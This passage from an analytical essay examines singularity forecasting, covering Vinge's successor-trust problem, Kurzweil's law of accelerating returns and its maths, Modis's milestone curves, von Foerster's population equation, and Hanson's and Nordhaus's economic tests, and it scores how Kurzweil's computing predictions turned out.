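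The machine can still approve a successor whose logic is weaker than its own, because a stronger system can often establish that a weaker one is sound. But then each generation has to reason with a weaker logic than the one before, even though the machines are supposed to improve. Researchers have found ways to weaken the requirement, but some of these create a new problem. For example, if a machine's only task is to make sure that somebody eventually presses a button, and it trusts its successor completely, it can leave the job to the successor, which can reason in the same way and leave it to the next. The button is never pressed, because every machine concludes that a later one will press it.

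These results show that Vinge's problem applies to any mind trying to predict a more intelligent one. A superintelligence about to build its successor would face it too. The results do not show that machines cannot improve themselves safely. Engineers accept designs on good evidence without complete proof, and a machine might do the same.

### Checking without predicting

The third step of Vinge's argument is more clearly wrong about checking than about predicting, because people can often confirm that an answer is correct without being able to find it. For example, people who could not solve a sudoku can still check a completed one.

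The clearest examples come from mathematics. Some AI models write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose software checks every step of an argument. A mathematician who could not have predicted how one of these proofs would go, or whether the model would find one, can still run the checker to confirm that the conclusion follows. The checker is a fairly simple program that cannot devise proofs.

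Such checking still needs people. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the theorem people care about, because the software verifies only the statement it is given. Without a formal proof, experts have to read the argument and may miss an error. A verified proof may also be hard to understand, so a mathematician can know that a theorem is true but have little idea why.

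Outside mathematics, people seldom know so clearly what to check. They could ask a superintelligence for a bridge and test it. But if they asked for a plan to reorganize an economy over fifty years, they could not test it fully until the fifty years were over, and to judge it in advance they would have to predict its effects.

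## The claim that technology accelerates along predictable curves

Kurzweil predicted a date for the arrival of superhuman minds, though Vinge doubted that anyone could see past it. As an inventor in the 1970s, Kurzweil noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, even when they work. He began to track how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving so that he could design products for the components that would be available at launch. In the 1980s he extended the same trends decades ahead.

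Kurzweil blames most bad forecasts on what he calls the "intuitive linear" view. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people expect the next fifty years to bring about as much change as the last fifty. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the Human Genome Project as an example. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and the plan was to finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace the job would have taken ten thousand years. If output doubles every year, the running total (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on) passes ten thousand in the fourteenth year. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

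Someone can accept all this and still think technological change is too irregular to forecast by date. Alvin Toffler, whom Yudkowsky listed in this school with a question mark, argued in *Future Shock* (1970) that change was arriving faster than people could adapt to it, which is roughly the core claim of accelerating change. He did not fit curves to it. Kurzweil makes the strong claim, that the acceleration follows a law.

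### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2001 essay presents the law as a list of observations about evolution, a word he uses for technology as well as living things. The argument has four steps:

1. An evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to make the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. The process therefore speeds up, and its "returns" (speed, power, value for money) grow exponentially.
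2. As a method becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on improving it. The growth rate itself then grows, which makes the growth double exponential.
3. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then very fast, and then levels off as it uses up its potential.
4. When one paradigm levels off, another replaces it, and the growth of the technology as a whole continues.

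He applies the first step to the history of life. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Technology then took over because it could change faster than DNA. On his chart of milestones, two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, and fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

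The third and fourth steps address the objection that exponential growth always runs out of something. Rabbits released in Australia, for example, multiplied exponentially until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are much harder to exhaust, the tools it has already made and the variety of its surroundings. For living things, that variety means mutation, and for technology it means human ingenuity and changing markets. He concedes that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but he does not expect civilization to come near that limit this century.

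Moore's law is Kurzweil's standard example of a single paradigm. By his count it was the fifth in computing, after electromechanical calculators (used in the 1890 American census), relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional chips would come next.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. A chain of S-curves adds up to a smooth exponential only if each new paradigm arrives at about the time the old one levels off and then improves by a similar factor. If a successor comes fifteen years late, the curve has a fifteen-year plateau, and any forecast that relied on the curve is wrong by about that much. The first three steps do not show that successors will arrive on time. Kurzweil expects them to because this had happened four times in computing, which is encouraging,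 but four cases are a small number on which to base a law of nature.

John Smart, another advocate on Yudkowsky's list, argues that the Singularity is the inevitable result of what he calls MEST compression, the tendency of advancing systems to do more with less matter, energy, space and time.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil found exponential trends in DNA sequencing, computer memory, communications and the number of machines connected to the internet. But his main evidence is a plot of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he worked out how many instructions per second a buyer got for $1,000, adjusted for inflation.

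On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by ten, exponential growth makes a straight line, but Kurzweil's data points curved upward. Computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Kurzweil concluded that the growth was faster than exponential and that the trend did not depend on Moore's law, since it was much older than the integrated circuit.

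He then fitted a formula to the data. If $S$ is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year $Y$,

$$S = 10^{\,6 \times 3.4^{(Y-1900)/100} \,-\, 11}$$

The formula gives $10^{-5}$ calculations per second in 1900, or a little under one a day, and about 2.5 billion per second in 2000. The implied doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, then to eleven months in 2023 and eight months in 2045.

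The upward bend is gentle, since the growth rate takes about 57 years to double, so it affects distant forecasts much more than near ones. Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 buys $10^{16}$ calculations per second in 2023, which is his 2005 estimate for a human brain. If growth had continued at its 2000 pace, that would happen in 2026. His date for $1,000 to buy the capacity of ten billion brains is 2049, and without the bend it would be about 2066.

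### Deriving the double exponential

The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, derives this kind of curve from a small model with two main quantities. $V$ is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and $W$ is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them.

The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and the second is that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers find out more:

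$$V = c_1 W, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 V$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c_1 c_2 W, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = W_0\, e^{c_1 c_2 t}$$

Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. This describes a world with the first step of the law but not the second.

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds a third quantity, $N$, for the resources that society devotes to computing. In the 1940s the whole computer industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year. He assumes that $N$ grows exponentially and that knowledge now grows in proportion to resources multiplied by computing power:

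$$N = c_3 e^{c_4 t}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = c_2 N V = c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}\, W$$

Dividing both sides by $W$ gives its percentage growth rate, $c_1 c_2 c_3\, e^{c_4 t}$, which is itself growing exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

$$W = W_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{c_1 c_2 c_3}{c_4}\, e^{c_4 t}\right)$$

The algebra is right, but the model produces the second exponential only because Kurzweil assumes that $N$ grows at its own steady rate, whatever happens to $W$. His verbal argument, however, is that people spend more on computing *because* it is improving. If so, $N$ should depend on $W$, and Sandberg points out that this would change the kind of curve the model produces.

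The 2001 essay got the same derivation wrong. Its formula raises a constant to a power proportional to $t$, then raises the result to another power proportional to $t$. The essay calls this a double exponential, but the combined exponent is proportional to $t^2$, so the percentage growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. The 2005 version corrects the mistake, which did not affect Kurzweil's dates because he fitted his forecasting formula directly to the 49 machines.

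### Why Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity

Kurzweil calls the assumption that $V$ is proportional to $W$ conservative because, in his view, separate innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit, a better wiring method and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they make it eight times as fast.

The appendix goes on to ask what happens if the rate of progress multiplies in this way, so that each unit of knowledge raises it by a constant factor $C$:

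$$\frac{dW}{dt} = C^W, \qquad C > 1$$

If $W$ starts at zero, it grows slowly at first and then reaches infinity at $t = 1/\ln C$. With $C = 1.1$ and time in years, that takes ten and a half years. The appendix also covers powers of $W$ above 1, with the same result.

The assumption that Kurzweil thinks is more realistic leads to a growth law that he rejects for two reasons. The first is that infinite knowledge is "hard to imagine" when matter and energy are apparently finite, but this does not rule out the law for the years before the critical date. The second reason, that the trends to date match a double exponential, is better, although the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart early on.

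He also offers a second route to the double exponential, which does without $N$. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, proposed that the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its users. Kurzweil thinks this is too generous. If the internet doubled in size, it would become more valuable to him, but not twice as valuable. He estimates the value to each user as the logarithm of the number of users $n$, which makes the total proportional to $n \log n$. If knowledge gains from its own size in the same way, then

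$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W + W \ln W$$

and the solution is again a double exponential. If knowledge followed Metcalfe's rule instead, it would grow in proportion to $W^2$ and reach infinity at a definite date. The difference between a finite and an infinite curve thus comes down to a judgement about how much a bigger network is worth to each person in it, which Kurzweil supports mainly by reflecting on his own use of the internet.

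He describes his Singularity as the nearly vertical part of the curve, where growth rates are enormous but finite, so it contains no mathematical discontinuity. It would look like a break in history only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He bases this on his estimate that the "paradigm-shift rate", the overall pace of technical innovation, doubles every ten years.

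This is easy to check. Let one year of progress at the 2000 rate be the unit. After $t$ years the rate is $2^{t/10}$, and adding it up over the first $T$ years gives

$$\int_0^T 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/10} - 1\right) \approx 14.4\left(2^{T/10} - 1\right)$$

Over the full century, this comes to about 14,800 years of progress. Kurzweil also says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, but the formula gives 67 years of progress in that time and a full century of progress in about 30.

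| Period | Progress according to Kurzweil (2005) | Rate doubling smoothly every ten years | Each decade counted at its final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2000 | about 20 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| The next 25 years | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
| 2000–2100 | about 20,000 years | 14,800 years | 20,460 years |

The last column uses the speed reached at the end of each decade for the whole decade. The 2000s count as ten years at double speed, the 2010s as ten years at four times, and the first half of the 2020s as five years at eight times, for a total of exactly 100. Since this reproduces all three of Kurzweil's figures, he may have calculated them the same way.

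The 2001 essay offers another possible explanation: the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. A very small increase would be enough for the larger claim. If the doubling time shrank steadily from ten years in 2000 to nine in 2100, the century would produce about 20,000 years of progress. But to fit a century of progress into the first 25 years, the doubling time would have to fall to just under five years by 2025. If it kept shrinking at that pace, the century's total would exceed $10^{17}$ years, so no single steady speed-up gives both figures.

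These errors do little to weaken his argument. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, each year of one century produces 1,024 times as much progress as the same year of the century before, so his claim of a roughly thousandfold difference between the two centuries is arithmetically sound. However, it is hard to define a year of progress.

Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* takes progress to mean some advance in human knowledge, understanding or well-being. A doubling every ten years then implies that humanity made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before, which the post considers plainly wrong. Kurzweil might not see this as a problem. He wrote that there was more advancement in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole of the nineteenth, and he thinks the doubling time was longer in the past, which would make the distant past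 count for more. But he offers no unit of progress that could settle the question.

Productivity is one possible measure of this acceleration. According to a column in TCS Daily (2005), if innovation drives productivity and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. It would rise from 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005 to 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after that. Average income would grow from $35,000 to more than $250,000 by 2025, in constant dollars. Actual incomes grew far less. Kurzweil had not made that forecast, so its failure doesn't refute him, but it suggests that his paradigm-shift rate measures something very different from economic output.

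Another of Kurzweil's illustrations has caused confusion. The book says that twenty years of progress will take fourteen years from 2000, and the next twenty only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, assumes that the time keeps halving forever and derives absurdities from that assumption. Infinitely many steps would then take 28 years in total, giving a finite-time singularity in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten years, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years. The blocks shorten by a smaller proportion each time, and their total length grows without limit.

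### From the curve to the dates

Kurzweil often writes that technology is approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend first becomes noticeable. But an exponential has no knee of its own. On a chart that ends in 2000, the curve seems to turn upward in the 1990s, and on a chart of the same trend that ends in 2050, it seems to do so in the 2040s. To get a date out of such a curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold and ask when the curve will cross it. Most of Kurzweil's dated forecasts from 2001 and 2005 are of this kind:

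| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| By 2010 | Supercomputers have the hardware capacity of a human brain |
| Around 2020 | Personal computers have it |
| About 2023 | $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain |
| Mid-2020s | Effective software models of human intelligence exist |
| End of the 2020s | Computers pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges take it for a human |
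| About 2037 | One cent buys the capacity of one human brain |
| 2045 | The Singularity |
| About 2049 | $1,000 buys the capacity of all human brains |
| About 2059 | One cent buys the capacity of all human brains |

The hardware dates are not very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing capacity, because a quantity that doubles every year or so grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Kurzweil's appendix also gives an estimate of $10^{19}$ calculations per second for a simulation that reproduces every important detail of every neuron. This is a thousand times the figure he used, but on his curve it delays the $1,000 brain only from 2023 to about 2031.

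Kurzweil has no comparable curve for software, though he says that hardware alone will not produce intelligence. He expected researchers to get the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he argued that they would have it in time because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that this shows only that the work is speeding up, not how much of it remains, so it cannot establish that the software will be ready when the hardware is.

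The same page reconstructs how Kurzweil arrives at 2045 in the book. He expects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about $10^{17}$ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10^{12}$ dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore provide at least $10^{26}$ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He does not count this as the Singularity, because it does not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 will buy $10^{26}$ calculations per second and each year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains today.

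AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a factor of a billion. If the world added brainpower equal to that of the entire human race every year from the early 2030s, something disruptive would presumably happen well before the 2040s. A factor of a billion makes sense for setting the latest possible date for the change, but Kurzweil uses it to set the date itself.

His figures also do not fit his own curve. Going from $10^{17}$ to $10^{26}$ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. The formula in the appendix gives doubling times of ten months in 2030 and eight months in 2045, and it does not reach $10^{26}$ until 2049. Four years hardly matter in a forecast of this sort, but 2045 is a much rougher estimate than a single year suggests, and it depends at least as much on the choice of threshold as on the choice of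 curve.

### What the 2024 book kept and changed

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps 2045 as the date of the singularity and still expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He writes that "we have kept on schedule". His older and newer forecasts of the size of the change are harder to compare. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2025 text on his ideas, quotes his older forecast that people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. The introduction to the 2024 book refers to millions of times the computing power that biology provides.

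He also explains the word differently now. When he mentioned the idea that nobody can comprehend the Singularity in 2001, it was mainly to disagree with it. Now he says he uses the term as a metaphor because it captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence". This is closer to Vinge's view, though Kurzweil still expects enhanced minds to keep up.

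The most important change is that the new book describes the growth of computing power per dollar from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil gave the endpoints as 0.000007 and 135 billion calculations per second for a constant dollar, which implies an average doubling time of about a year and a half. The book puts the improvement since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, or a doubling about every sixteen months. Under the old formula, the doubling time would have fallen to eleven months by 2023, and on these figures the $1,000 computer of that year fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 75. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, which puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, says the new book makes no quantified predictions.

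Some people who work with the same data still see the upward bend. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's original plot and argues that the faster-than-exponential trend has held since 1900. It calculates that computing will become about ten times cheaper by 2030 if growth from 2023 is only exponential, and about a thousand times cheaper if the bend continues.

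## Whether the historical and present-day record shows such curves

Kurzweil claimed that his law holds for evolution and technology in general, so computer prices alone cannot confirm or refute it. Researchers have also looked for accelerating curves in lists of historical milestones, world population, economic output and, more recently, the abilities of AI systems. Sandberg points out that such records are evidence only about accelerating change. They probably cannot support or refute the unpredictability thesis or the intelligence explosion, because nothing in the past corresponds to a mind smarter than ours.

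### Twenty-eight milestones since the big bang

The charts of milestones in *The Singularity Is Near* rely heavily on data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe. His sources included Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. He grouped the lists' 302 events into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet.

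To get from dates to a curve, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If $I$ is that common importance and $\Delta T_i$ is the gap after milestone $i$, the change it introduced is

$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts for ten times as much change as one followed by a 500-year gap. This measure uses only the dates, so the calculated change is wrong if the lists leave out an important event.

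Modis fitted two curves to the result, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that gives the slope of an S-curve. The S-curve came out ahead, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but an ordinary statistical test would reject neither. It put the fastest change in history at around 1990. The two fits are close together up to that point and then diverge enormously, as the forecasts in Modis (2012), *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, make clear:

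| Future milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 |

The word "exponential" is misleading here because Modis measured growth per milestone, not per year. If each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. His curve therefore has a finite-time singularity in the early 2020s when plotted against calendar years.

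Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, noticed that the same is true of Kurzweil's version of the data. If $y$ is the number of milestones per year, the best fit is

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t}$$

so the next milestone is always due in about half the time that remains until 2029. An exponential in calendar time fits far worse. Kurzweil called the pattern exponential, although his book illustrates a mathematical singularity with a curve of exactly this shape, a few pages from the milestones. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who compiled his own list without knowing about Modis's, had data that gave almost the same curve and a date of 2027. Korotayev doubts that anything will become infinite or even extremely fast around then. He thinks the date more probably marks the point where the acceleration ends.

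### Who chose the milestones

Kurzweil presented his data as fifteen independent sources. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) replied that one was the average of thirteen others and another consisted of his own guesses. A third came from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, who had supplied events without dates, so Modis had added the dates himself. One of the remaining lists was a biology professor's homework assignment, which had since disappeared from the internet. Modis later counted twelve independent lists. He was an irritable reviewer and admitted that he gave up on Kurzweil's book at around page 150, but he knew this data firsthand.

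His criticism also weakens his own conclusion, because whether change peaked around 1990 depends on the last few milestones, where the data are weakest. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century, and Modis added his own partly to fill that gap. Several recent milestones appeared on just one list, so he could not calculate an error from the spread of dates and assigned them an average error instead.

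Even with more independent lists, people would still know more about recent events and tend to find them more important. Suppose great events happened at a constant rate throughout history, but the chance of one getting onto a list was inversely proportional to its age. The list would then have as many entries for the period from 100 to 1,000 years ago as for the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. This is Korotayev's curve, except that it reaches infinity on the day somebody writes the list. A historian with the same bias in 1900 would have found events accelerating toward a peak around 1900.

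Modis and Panov both compiled their lists around 2000, so this bias would produce a date roughly in the 2020s even without any acceleration. The close fit, with a correlation of 0.999, is also less impressive than it looks, because on a list that runs to the present, the gap after a milestone can never be longer than the time between that milestone and today. Over billions of years, the two are bound to shrink together.

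Sandberg's review includes other such curves. Gerald Hawkins's equation for fundamental shifts in human thinking, based on five data points, converges on 2053. Another group fitted a curve to the major economic crises of Western civilization and got a date of about 2080. Sandberg adds that people who already believe in a certain kind of singularity are more likely to try fitting the corresponding curve.

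Modis eventually raised the problem himself in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, where he wondered whether there had been any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was.

It seems too sceptical to explain the apparent acceleration only as an effect of memory. Human life changed more in the last ten thousand years, which brought farming, cities and writing to most of the world, than in the ten thousand years around 100,000 BC. That difference is enough to support the core claim of accelerating change, but the strong claim needs a curve precise enough to date future events, and the milestones don't provide one.

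### How the milestone forecasts turned out

In an update twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis noted that none of the milestones that the exponential curve predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. He thought a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might turn out to be the milestone that the S-curve predicted for about 2033.

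In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) moves his date for AI forward to 2023, 28 years after his date for the internet. He uses a shorter list of fourteen milestones, starting with the control of fire. The exponential had implied a wait of about 13 years and the S-curve 38, so the S-curve was closer, but not by much.

He now places AI at the top of the curve and expects the next milestone around 2050, with less impact. By his formula, however, nobody can calculate how much change a milestone introduced until the next one arrives, so he extrapolated AI's position from the thirteen earlier milestones. If the next milestone came in 2030, the gap would be 7 years instead of 27, AI would count for almost four times as much change, and the peak would not be where he puts it.

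Modis prefers S-curves because he holds that every exponential in nature is the early part of one. This is plausible, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict when growth will level off without knowing the ceiling. In a 2012 chapter, he expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans, and at 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union within ten years. Both shares are now far higher. He also thought that the number of transistors in a microprocessor would grow by less than a factor of eight before reaching its limit. Intel's Poulson processor, which he expected that year, had about 3 billion transistors, and Apple put 92 billion into a laptop chip in 2023.

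In the chapter, Modis's S-curve for world population levels off at about 9 billion when fitted to twentieth-century data, but at 1.75 trillion, around the year 2700, when fitted to data since the time of Christ. He gives the second ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75%, which is far too small to explain the difference.

### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

Population is better data than milestones because its unit, one person, is the same in every century. Population data also produced the most famous prediction of a finite-time singularity. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

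Biologists usually assume that a population's growth rate falls as it gets more crowded, which leads to an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois thought people might be different. Because people can communicate, they can cooperate against nature instead of only competing with one another, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people $N$:

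$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{1 + 1/k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

They fitted the three constants to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Since $k$ is almost exactly 1, growth is very nearly proportional to the square of the quantity. The typical error was about 7%. According to the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years using the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30.

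The exact day was a joke. The fit gave an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The formula was a serious one, though, and comparing it with rounded United Nations estimates shows how it failed:

| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth rate on the curve | Actual growth rate |
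|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

Writers disagree about when population stopped following the curve. Sandberg writes that it has not fitted since 1970. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, considers the formula right until the 1990s, and IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the change at around 1993. The table shows why these dates differ. In 1970 the population was larger than the formula predicted and was also growing faster. Its growth rate had already passed its peak, which Cohen, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted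 by von Foerster* (2026), dates to the early 1960s. By the mid-1970s the growth rate had dropped below the curve's. But the population had started more than 10% above the predicted figure, so the prediction took another twenty years to catch up.

The curve's population forecasts remained good for about two decades after the process it described had stopped. Anyone who checked only the totals in 1985 would have seen nothing wrong. The same could happen with any accelerating trend, which is a good reason to watch the growth rate as well as the level.

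Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that people misread the 1960 paper, which he calls tongue-in-cheek. The 1960 paper's closing pages do discuss a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady, with an estimate that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly without the taxes on large families that the paper mentions among the proposals of the time.

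### Kremer's model and the link that broke

The economist Michael Kremer gave the population curve an economic explanation in 1993. In his model, a larger population contains more people who have useful ideas, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. In the version Sandberg reviews, technology $A$ grows in proportion to itself and to the population $L$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = B L A$$

Output depends on technology and labour, with diminishing returns, so $Y = Y_0 (AL)^{1-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Kremer also followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that whenever people have more than they need to survive, their numbers grow until the surplus is gone. Output per person therefore stays fixed, and the equations combine into

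$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{B(1-\alpha)}{\alpha} L^2$$

which again becomes infinite at a definite date. Kremer found that the growth rate of population had indeed been roughly proportional to its size for most of history. He also had a neater test. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa and from one another. When Europeans reached them, the technology of these regions was in the order the model predicts, most advanced where the population had been largest.

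The Malthusian assumption later failed because people had fewer children as they became richer, so better technology no longer produced a proportionally larger supply of inventors. An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019) calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Francis Heylighen, whose ideas Sandberg discusses, thinks the acceleration may have survived in another form, since parents with fewer children invest more in each child and those children contribute more. That could be true, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because population no longer counts as evidence either way.

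### Growth in steps

Robin Hanson examined estimates of world output over the last two million years and found that a smooth accelerating curve fitted them worse than a series of plain exponentials. As Sandberg summarizes the results, each period had its own roughly constant growth rate:

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
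| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

This acceleration is very different from Kurzweil's, in which progress gets a little faster every decade. In Hanson's account, growth hardly speeds up for thousands of years and then becomes a hundred or more times faster within less than one of the old doubling times. A forecaster in 1500 who extrapolated the farming economy would have seen no sign of the coming change in the curve itself.

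Hanson thought a fourth mode could begin this century if each mode lasts about the same number of doublings. With another speed-up of 140 to 250 times, world output would double every nine to sixteen days. This projection rests on only two earlier transitions, and Hanson considered the evidence weak.

The last doubling time, 6.3 years, implies growth of nearly 12% a year, but the world economy has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades. Hanson allows for this in his best fit by treating industry as working together with farming instead of replacing it, so that growth approaches the new rate only gradually. However, growth has not kept rising since he published the estimate in 1998, as this fit implies it should have.

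### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked what the statistics would look like if computing were about to make growth explode. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, describes two ways computing could cause this.

The first works through what people buy. Computing improves extremely fast, but it is only part of the economy. If people spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these get cheaper, the fast-growing part eventually becomes nearly all of the economy. If they spend a shrinking share, the slow parts, such as housing and haircuts, come to dominate and hold growth down however good computers get.

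The second works through production. If computers and other capital can replace workers, not just assist them, firms can increase output by adding capital even when labour is scarce. Capital owners' share of national income should then rise towards 100%, capital should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should speed up.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. The goods whose prices fell fastest did not take a growing share of spending, and productivity growth had slowed. A few signs pointed towards a singularity, including capital's rising share of income, but Nordhaus calculated that they would take about a century to reach the necessary level at the pace of the time. The 2021 version keeps this conclusion. Both versions show that half a century of very rapid progress in computer hardware had not accelerated the American economy as a whole, but they appeared before ChatGPT,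 so they don't measure the effect of recent AI.

An S-curve did no better at predicting the same economy. Modis's 2012 chapter reports that an S-curve fitted American output about three times as well as an exponential, and concludes that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Corrected for inflation, the economy added more output in the ten years after 2013 than in the ten years before, though a severe recession reduced the earlier decade's gain.

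### How Kurzweil's forecasts have fared

In 2010 Kurzweil marked his own earlier predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to mark them, and they judged somewhat fewer than half true or mostly true. They passed only about a quarter of the predictions for 2019. Much of the difference comes from wording that let Kurzweil count a technology as having arrived when it existed, while a stricter judge might want people to be using it.

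His forecasts about computing power are easier to score because they contain numbers:

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches $10^{16}$ calculations per second by 2010 | About a year late: Japan's K computer did so in November 2011 |
| A personal computer does so around 2020 | Missed |
| $1,000 buys $10^{16}$ calculations per second in about 2023 | Missed by a factor of about 75, on Kurzweil's own later figures |
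| Computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s | Passed in short conversations, undecided in long ones |

A newer machine does not change the third result much. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, a little over $1,000 in 2000 dollars. By Nvidia's specifications, it performs about $10^{14}$ calculations per second at standard 32-bit precision. That is a hundredth of the 2023 target, and the formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a higher target of $5 \times 10^{16}$ for 2025.

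Nvidia also advertises the card at about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second, only a third of the target. This counts crude operations on four-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half of them. Neural networks can often work with such numbers, so the figure has some meaning, but Kurzweil did not rate a 1950 calculator that way for his chart. The meaning of "one calculation" has changed enough over a century to shift the result by a factor of thirty.

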